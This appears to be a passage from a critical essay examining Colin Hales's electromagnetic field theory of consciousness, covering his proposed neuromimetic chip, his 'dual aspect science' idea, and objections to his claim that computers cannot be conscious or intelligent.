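### Why C1 does not rule out computers

Hales and Ericson's own list of electromagnetic objects includes cars, computers, lunch and piles of dirt. Kitchener and Hales add the heart and the pancreas. An argument from C1 to the conclusion that computers lack experience would therefore have to go something like this:

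1. Brains consist of electromagnetic fields.
2. So do computers, cars and pancreases.
3. Brains produce experience and pancreases presumably don't, so the organisation of the fields must make the difference.
4. A computer running a model of a brain has fields that are organised differently from a brain's.
5. So the computer has no experience.

The last step requires the further premise that the relevant organisation is the physical layout of the fields rather than the pattern of information processing, which a brain and a computer could share. Computationalists deny this premise, and C1 is compatible with either view.

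Hales and his co-authors give a few reasons that might support the premise, one being that the brain's fields are the only thing known to produce experience. This justifies caution about computers, but every known conscious being also has living cells and a blood supply, and Hales doesn't think a machine would need those.

Another reason is that experience is unified. Someone watching a red ball bounce has one experience of it, not separate experiences of redness, roundness and movement. Fields from many sources also add up to a single field, whereas bricks in a wall remain separate bricks. However, the fields in a computer add up the same way. Adding fields also loses information about where they came from, because many different sets of sources can produce the same total at a given point. Hales and Pockett make a similar complaint about voltages. If a neuron responds only to the total field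 at its membrane, its response doesn't depend on which other neurons produced that total. So it isn't obvious that a field integrates information in the way the unity of experience seems to require.

Kitchener and Hales also argue that if computation does everything the brain does, consciousness has nothing left to do. One could raise the same objection to fields. If the force law at the start of this section determines how every charge in the brain moves, experience has nothing left to do unless it is the field itself. If Hales can give that answer, a computationalist can likewise answer that experience is the computation.

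Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, sort objections to conscious digital machines by how much each rules out. They put electromagnetic field theories in the strictest group, the objections that would make consciousness impossible in any digital machine. They also note that rhythmic brain activity is compatible with consciousness depending on computation. The objection rules out digital consciousness only for someone who already accepts that the field itself is essential.

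### McFadden's change of position and Sanfey's criticism

McFadden agrees with Hales about fields but has disagreed with him about intelligence. In his 2023 paper he called intelligence "substrate independent", meaning that neurons, electronic circuits and even insect colonies can all have it. He argued that consciousness needs a field that influences what the system does, and engineers design ordinary computers to prevent such influence. He predicted that these computers would never be conscious, and accepted that a single clear counterexample would refute his kind of theory.

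McFadden moved much closer to Hales in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* (2025). He now argues that general intelligence is a product of consciousness, so conventional computers can have neither, and he proposes hybrid hardware that would compute partly with fields. He could reconcile the two papers by saying that the first was about intelligence in general and the second about *general* intelligence, but the prediction about machines is new and much bolder.

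His main argument is that people can solve certain problems only consciously, such as freeing a rope from the spokes of a bicycle wheel. The earlier paper contains a good reply, where McFadden mentions that people can do long division in their heads only consciously, but the simplest pocket calculator does it easily. If humans need consciousness for a task, it doesn't follow that a machine would. The bicycle example is also less convincing now, at least as a question in words, since chatbots can readily explain how to get the rope out.

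Pockett takes the opposite view to both men. McFadden classifies her theory as one in which conscious fields do not influence behaviour. On that view, a computer could in principle do everything a person does while feeling nothing, so although Pockett worked with Hales on the physics of fields, her theory does not support his claim about intelligence. Pockett (2012), in *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, accepts that many of the brain's fields are not conscious and proposes a testable hypothesis about what distinguishes the ones that are, a question Hales leaves open.

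Hales's view of what the fields contribute is less clear. *Conscious simultaneity with continuous motion* (Sanfey, 2026) describes his theory as saying that field effects around single ion channels create condensates, a kind of collective physical state, that are accessible only from the first-person perspective. John Sanfey, who has a rival field theory, objects that the condensates are local, short-lived and uncoordinated, and that their informational role is "unspecified".

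The objection that the fields are uncoordinated doesn't fit what Hales wrote with Pockett. Hales and Pockett stress that channels must act together in space and time to produce a strong field. They also describe fields that extend from a single membrane to the whole tissue and feed back on their own sources.

Sanfey has a better case about information. Hales and Pockett say that coordinated fields have functional consequences, but they don't say what any particular field pattern represents or how a neuron would use it. Hales and Ericson say that fields both carry out the brain's signalling and produce experience, and add that the reasons are yet to come. A theory that predicts a permanent deficit in computers needs to explain what the field does that a computer can't.

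Herreras (2016), in *Local Field Potentials*, gives a reason not to look for the answer in field strength alone. The size of a recorded potential depends mainly on the geometry of the current sources, so similar levels of neural activity can produce potentials that differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Dual aspect science

Hales thinks the missing explanation will require a change in science itself. He set out the idea in a 2009 paper, "Dual aspect science", and developed it in a 2014 book, *The Revolutions of Scientific Structure*. The second part of his paper with Ericson gives a later version.

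It begins by criticizing consciousness research. A scientist who studies someone else's experience observes only a report of it, which Hales and Ericson call "highly curated" hearsay. The scientist also relies on their own experience to observe the report, as with all evidence. Researchers are therefore using experience to explain experience, and Hales and Ericson think this is why thirty years of studying correlates have produced no explanation.

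Hales and Ericson call existing scientific laws "laws of appearances". Such a law predicts what an observer will find, and presupposes that observer. Scientists check each other's results, so the law doesn't depend on any particular person, but Hales and Ericson say it still depends on whatever physics produces human experience in general.

Hales and Ericson want a second kind of scientific law, one that describes what the universe consists of. If it consists of a huge network of some basic element, X, researchers would try out candidates for X, mathematically or on computers, and look for one whose networks behave like space, atoms and electromagnetic fields. They would keep the familiar laws unchanged and use them to check the candidates. Once a network reproduced the fields of a brain, they could compare the description of those fields in terms of X with the description in terms of the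 familiar laws. Hales and Ericson hope this comparison would reveal why there is an observer at all.

Nobody has written down a law that does this. Hales and Ericson mention several candidates for X, including the strings of string theory, cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to simple rules) and the elements of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's information exceeds that of its parts. These are existing lines of research, and the paper gives no case of one producing an observer. Some principle would also have to link X to experience, and Hales and Ericson write that they "do not know what this principle is".

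The distinction between the two kinds of law is also less clear than it looks. Scientists need experience to test Newton's second law, but the law is about force and mass, not observers. Astronomers likewise need telescopes to test laws about stars. Testing the new laws would also require observers, as Hales and Ericson accept. Using experience to study experience isn't necessarily circular, since people have learned a lot about eyes by looking at them.

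Bertrand Russell raised a deeper problem in the 1920s, when he argued that physics describes how things are related but not what they are like in themselves. Some philosophers have since suggested that experience belongs to the part that physics leaves out. Hales's laws of structure would also be abstract descriptions of how things are related, even though his view sounds close to this one. If a complete description of electromagnetic fields doesn't explain why a brain feels anything, it is hard to see why a complete description of X would.

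The proposal also doesn't distinguish brains from computers. Hales and Ericson say that everything, including general-purpose computers, consists of X. Even if they identified the right X, they would still have to show that experience requires it to be arranged as it is in a brain rather than as it is in a computer.

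## The proposed chip, and what Hales says today's AI lacks

Hales wants to test by experiment whether a mind needs brain-like fields, which requires a machine that has them. He described one in a preprint first posted in 2020, *The Model-less Neuromimetic Chip and its Normalization of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence*. He calls the device a neuromimetic chip and thinks of it as inorganic brain tissue. It would produce the kind of electric and magnetic fields that nerve tissue produces, without running a program or containing a model of a neuron. He expects a large enough version to give off signals like those EEG picks up from a head.

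The chip would reproduce both action potentials, the pulses that travel along a neuron's membrane, and ephaptic coupling, in which neurons affect each other through the electromagnetic field. Both kinds of signalling come from the same bursts of current through the membrane. In The Conversation, Hales compared action potentials to an old telephone exchange and ephaptic coupling to mobile phones.

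Hales explained the cycle to the AGI mailing list in May 2015, in emails that Rob (2015), another member, quotes. Together with what he later told Hunt, they give roughly this sequence:

1. Many ion channels close together open at once, and current crosses the membrane.
2. Charge runs short on one side and piles up on the other. This separation of charge, called a dipole, produces an electric field that reaches beyond the cell.
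3. The field adds to the fields already present at other membranes. If it reduces the voltage across a membrane that is close to firing, that cell fires sooner. If it increases the voltage, the cell is less likely to fire.
4. The first cell restores its chemical balance and its field fades, much as a capacitor discharges and recharges.
5. The cells that fired produce fields of their own, which act on their neighbours in turn, including the first cell.

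The field's direction matters in the third step, because a field that runs along the other membrane has little effect on the voltage across it. Distance matters even more, because a dipole's field falls off with the cube of the distance, so at a cell twice as far away it is an eighth as strong. Hales says that the fields of tens of thousands of cells within half a millimetre can still add up to enough for the cells to influence each other.

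A single ion channel opens and closes at random, and Hales estimates that about ten have to sit close together before their average behaviour becomes regular. He would leave out the randomness and build thin threads of current that behave regularly from the start. This is sensible engineering, but he could be wrong that the randomness doesn't matter, and he warns modellers about making this kind of judgement.

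Hales and Ericson would still use computers to design the chip, calculating its fields from Maxwell's equations. A chip factory would then build it, and the finished chip would produce the fields themselves. They say that factories can now routinely make features about 5 nanometres across, roughly the thickness of a membrane. This slightly overstates what factories can do, because "5-nanometre" is the trade name for a generation of chips whose wires are about 30 nanometres apart at their closest.

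### Why he counts neuromorphic chips as models

Engineers have been building brain-inspired "neuromorphic" chips for decades. When Stuart LaForge asked on the Extropy mailing list whether Hales had these in mind, Hales (2022) answered in *Neuromorphic Chips* that they are a fast, low-energy way of running a model, and that "none of the brain's signalling physics is involved". The voltages in a typical neuromorphic circuit rise and fall like a neuron's, but the charges move along different paths, so the circuit's fields have a different shape. Hales therefore puts it in the same category as a digital computer.

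Some neuromorphic engineers describe their work in similar terms. Stanford's *Our Technology* defines emulation as "a physical realization of a neural model" in hardware. However, it also says that as few as eight transistors can reproduce how a population of ion channels opens as the voltage changes, because the same physical forces are at work in both. The circuit therefore replicates the channels in one respect and models them in others, so Hales's categories are less separate than he suggests. He needs to show that replicating the fields is what matters.

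In August 2025, Hales complained on Bluesky of a "70+ year lack of genuine REPLICANT science", by which he meant work on artificial brain tissue that is neither a computer nor an abstract model. Two months later, the USC Viterbi announcement *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function* appeared to contradict him. It describes artificial neurons that "physically embody" the behaviour of living ones, and calls them a physical replication of the biological process. It lists their advantages as smaller chips and lower energy use. Hales could accept all of this and still ask whether the devices produce a neuron's fields and influence each other through them.

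In April 2026, a Northwestern team also reported printing flexible artificial neurons whose signals set off real neurons in slices of mouse brain, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Printed Neurons Communicate with Living Brain Cells* (2026). This shows that living cells will respond to a device that works quite differently inside. The result doesn't show that the device could replace a neuron, because an ordinary stimulating electrode can also make neurons fire.

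McFadden's hybrid hardware is the closest proposal to Hales's. McFadden treats the brain as two computers in one, an unconscious digital network of neurons and a conscious field. Hales doesn't divide the brain this way, because in his account the same currents produce both the pulses and the field. He accepts that the brain computes, but not that it is therefore a computer.

### What exists so far

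In June 2022, Hales told the AGI list that he was building the chip at the University of Melbourne and that it would be "AGI because it can't be anything else". That August, he told the Extropy list that he was making one patch of membrane at more than 50,000 times its natural size, with a single "big ugly 'ion channel'" in the middle. He was calibrating the equipment that would position the sensor. He predicted that the "endless argument" about computers and minds would be over by the end of the year.

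In his 2025 interview with Hunt, Hales held up a piece of artificial membrane made of copper and plastic, at 20,000 times natural size. It had taken two years to get that far. The piece had no ion channel, because he had built it to test how well it stored charge and how much leaked away.

At that scale, a membrane 5 nanometres thick becomes a tenth of a millimetre thick, about as thick as a sheet of paper. Producing a field as strong as the one in a real membrane would then take more than 1,000 volts. A scale model like this can test whether the parts work and whether the field has the right shape, but not whether such fields produce intelligence, which would require a great many of them acting on each other. Hales imagines shrinking the design and putting billions of copies on a three-dimensional chip. When Hunt asked him to suppose that early commercial chips existed in five years, he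 said this would take money he didn't have and was "never going to happen".

The chip is still a proposal with some early parts. The pictures of fields that Hales posted on Bluesky up to October 2025 came from calculations. In those posts and the interview, he does not report measuring a field from an artificial ion channel, let alone showing two artificial neurons influencing each other.

Hunt also said in the interview that the brain's fields are 5,000 times faster than neural firing and carry 125 billion times more information. He presented the first figure as his own finding and cubed it to get the second, and Hales agreed with both.

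The cube of a signal's speed measures how large a volume the signal can reach in a given time, not how much information it carries. Light travels almost 900,000 times faster than sound, but a lamp flashing Morse code carries no more information than a whistle sounding it at the same rate. Even the speed is less useful than it seems, because a field can cross the tissue almost instantly but the next cell still takes time to respond. The waves that Durand's team recorded in mouse tissue travelled slowly, even though fields carried them.

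### Testing the replica against a model

Hales thinks every other science of a natural process has both models and replications, which he now calls "simulants" and "replicants", and that only the science of intelligence lacks replications. He wants to build a replicant of brain tissue and a computed model of the same tissue, teach both the same things, and see where they differ. Testers would not know which was which. They could start with a single artificial cell and work up to whole robots. Living brains would be the standard for how fast each one learns and how well it copes with something new.

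In December 2020, Hales (2020) defended this plan on the AGI list as ordinary scientific method. He argued that if a whole field assumes computers can do what brains do, somebody should run a test that doesn't assume it. He quoted a passage from his preprint in which he did not contest that computers might match brains "under circumstances not yet understood". This position is better and much more careful than "it can't be anything else".

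Hales's case would be helped most if the replica learned and handled novelty like living tissue while the computed model fell short. The comparison is fair only if the model includes the fields, because a replica with fields could easily beat a model without them just because the model was incomplete. The experiment therefore needs three machines: the replica, a model of the neurons alone, and a model that also calculates the fields and their effects on firing. Hales needs the replica to beat the third machine after the builders have ruled out ordinary differences in speed, size and training.

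If the replica and the full model both work, and work equally well, Hales is wrong about intelligence. The evidence against him would be even stronger if the model coped with novelty and the replica didn't. If both failed, nobody would learn much, because artificial tissue can fail for many reasons, including bad wiring.

None of these results would directly show what either machine felt. Hales told Hunt that he and his colleague Peter Kitchener never talk about consciousness when they describe their robots, because nobody can make solid claims about it. When Hunt pointed out that much of Hales's writing is about consciousness, Hales agreed and said that funders still avoid the subject. He also acknowledged an ethical problem, since a machine that works as he hopes might be able to suffer, and he sees no way to find out without building it.

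### Could a simulation include the field?

Jason Resch raised an objection on the Extropy list the day Hales's paper with Ericson was announced. In *New article*, Resch (2022) thought the paper made a good case that models leave out what the field does, but he asked whether a model that included the field could have a first-person perspective, whatever hardware it ran on.

A member of the AGI list who posted as WriterOfMinds had already guessed at Hales's answer in 2020. WriterOfMinds took him to think that an algorithm for the brain's fields is still only a theory of cognition, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't get the computer wet. Hales replied by pointing to the passage where he left the possibility open. He was less accommodating in 2011, when someone on the Everything list brought up Turing machines, the idealised computers that can imitate one another. Hales answered that this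 had nothing to do with AGI, because computing is "emulation at best" and only replication would settle the question.

That answer keeps his position on consciousness consistent, because if experience consists of being a certain field, calculating the field won't produce it. But the answer doesn't work for intelligence. A field changes behaviour by pushing on charges, which changes when cells fire. A program that calculates the push can change the firing of its simulated cells in the same way, and a robot connected to it would move as if the field were there.

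Hales's own evidence about what the fields do comes largely from simulating them. He told Hunt that he did a small version of this calculation in his doctoral work, computing the field from one neuron and examining its influence on the part of another neuron where firing begins. He also said that researchers can't hope to measure the whole field in a cubic millimetre of cortex, which holds about 50,000 cells, and for now can only explore it by computer.

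Hales could argue instead that simulating a whole brain would be too slow. If every channel affects every other, doubling the number of channels quadruples the number of interactions. But fields add together, as he often stresses, and programmers have long used this to treat a distant cluster of charges as a single source, so that the work grows roughly in line with the number of channels. The work would still be enormous for a human brain, and a chip that produced its fields physically instead of calculating them might be far more efficient. That would be a good reason to build one, but it would not mean that computers can't be intelligent.

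Hales would have a stronger defence if he could find something in the brain's physics that no program can approximate well enough. Maxwell's equations don't seem to contain anything like that. Small errors would eventually make a simulation behave differently from the brain it copied, but two real brains also behave differently, and both can be intelligent. Hales could also say that the crucial physics is still unknown, but then he couldn't be confident that his chip will contain it.

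Steve Richfield, who was sympathetic to the field theory, raised a different objection in the 2015 exchange that Rob quotes. Hales had argued that matching the voltages isn't enough, because infinitely many fields can produce the same voltages. Richfield replied that the same ambiguity would defeat Hales's own theory unless neurons had some way of extracting information from the field, such as positive feedback. Hales answered that his design already has two kinds of feedback: each stretch of membrane sets off the next, and fields from elsewhere in the tissue help determine when a cell fires. This feedback explains how a weak field can have a large effect, but not how a neuron would distinguish between two fields that affect its membrane in the same way.

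Resch also asked why there are many minds if fields from all sources add up, since the whole planet would then seem to have a single field. The same question applies to the chip, because two chips on the same bench would have overlapping fields, and Hales would need a rule to decide whether they made one mind or two.

### Can computers handle novelty?

Hales told Hunt in 2025 that every kind of AI since the 1950s has shared "an inability to handle novelty". He defines intelligence as acquiring a new capability without help, so a machine's existing abilities don't count. By that measure he put the intelligence in current AI at "numerically zero". On Bluesky in December 2024, Hales blamed the failure to achieve AGI on researchers discarding the brain's electromagnetism. He therefore rejects forecasts that larger computers will produce AGI. He isn't optimistic that his own approach will succeed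 soon either, and told Hunt he didn't know whether he would live to see an artificial version of consciousness.

The claim that today's AI has "numerically zero" intelligence is hard to reconcile with its progress in mathematics. By 2026, AI systems had solved problems that had been open for years. Since nobody knew the answers beforehand, solving them looks like handling novelty. Hales could reply that the theorems were always implicit in the axioms, but that is equally true of theorems humans prove, and he presumably considers human mathematicians intelligent.

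Hales could more convincingly reply that his argument was always about empirical science. A mathematician or a computer can check a proof without observing anything, so the ambiguity of the senses, which Hales thinks only consciousness can overcome, doesn't arise. He could therefore concede mathematics to computers entirely and still maintain that a computer can't discover an unfamiliar law of nature by observing the world. But he would have to drop "numerically zero" and the idea that computers fail at every kind of novelty.

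AI research is closer to what Hales has in mind, because nobody can work out in advance how a new training method will turn out. A machine that chose training experiments and learned from the results would be doing a form of empirical science.

Such experiments take place inside computers, though, and their results come as data. Hales could say that people had already done the part he considers hardest, connecting signals to a world. If people also chose the tasks, he could add that he wants a machine that acquires new abilities on its own. Both points would fairly limit what a success could prove. But a human scientist who works from someone else's measurements is still doing science, and Hales would not usually deny that such a person is intelligent.

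ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of small interactive games, is closer in form to the PCST. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens, much as Hales's robot must in the reward room. But the games are software and give the player an exact picture of the board. Even a perfect score would not show whether a computer could do the same with a camera in an unfamiliar room.
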